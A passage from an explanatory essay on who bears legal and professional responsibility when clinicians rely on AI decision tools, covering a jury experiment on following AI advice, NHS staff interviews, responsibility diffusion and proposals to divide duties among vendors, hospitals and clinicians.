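| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard | No | No |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard | Yes | No |

The scenario came from an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues, in which US adults acted as potential jurors. They judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care less harshly than those who rejected it. But doctors who rejected nonstandard advice, and so gave standard care, got no similar protection. This pattern would make sense if people gave doctors credit both for giving standard care and for following the AI, because a doctor who received nonstandard advice could do only one of the two.

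The 2026 study repeated the test and extended it to German physicians and German laypeople. Its main hypothesis for the replication was a "Follow Both Model", and its title states the conclusion that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability. If real juries think this way, the law may discourage the independent judgment that makes review useful. A doctor who has good reasons to think Mrs. Dunne needs an unusual dose still takes the greatest legal risk when the AI recommends the usual one.

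A short story about one patient is only a rough guide to real cases, where lawyers call experts and jurors discuss the evidence. The hypotheses also concerned the doctor's decision, not how the public would divide blame among the doctor, the hospital and the company that made the tool.

### Blame for faults a clinician cannot detect

The strongest objection to holding clinicians responsible is that they are then blamed for faults they had no way of finding. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest the accident takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

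Some clinicians already feel exposed in this way. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 staff at one NHS trust, 28 of them clinicians. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients, but they relied on tools whose reasoning they could not inspect, and they did not know who would be liable if a tool malfunctioned. The interviews cover staff perceptions at one trust and do not show that courts or employers have blamed staff unfairly.

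Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, so a nurse who calls everyone on a flawed follow-up list has a good defence in court. She could still face a long investigation. If nobody directly involved in her care was negligent, it is also unclear whom Mrs. Dunne could claim against. The UK Commission recommends that health bodies work together to ensure that patients who receive poor care have access to redress.

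Another reply is that sharing responsibility could make care less safe. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes the theory of responsibility diffusion, in which people feel less accountable when several others are involved and so may check AI advice less carefully. A radiologist who believes the vendor is responsible for the image reader's mistakes has less reason to look closely at a scan marked clear. This is a good reason to keep clinicians responsible for checks they can make, but it does not justify blaming them for faults that checking would not reveal.

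Giving each party a different duty deals with both problems. The company that built the follow-up score would be responsible for choosing the label and disclosing it. The hospital would be responsible for testing the score on its own patients, comparing results across patient groups and giving staff enough time. The clinician would be responsible for using reasonable judgment about her patient and reporting problems she notices. According to HTN, the UK Commission proposes a similar arrangement, in which contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health profession regulators, also wants professional liability to be clearly defined and proportionate.

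Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the present situation an "accountability vacuum". She means that laws exist but responsibilities are poorly assigned or do not work in practice. She separates legal liability, professional accountability, hospital governance and regulatory oversight, which helps because a fault can require action under one and not another. For example, a regulator may need to order a correction to a score even if no clinician did anything wrong.

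In 2024, 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI reported in the survey that more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee (66%) or department leaders (60%). Each group may have its own job, or each may assume another is doing the evaluation. A hospital can find out by asking who is responsible for noticing if the follow-up score stops working, and what data that person would see.
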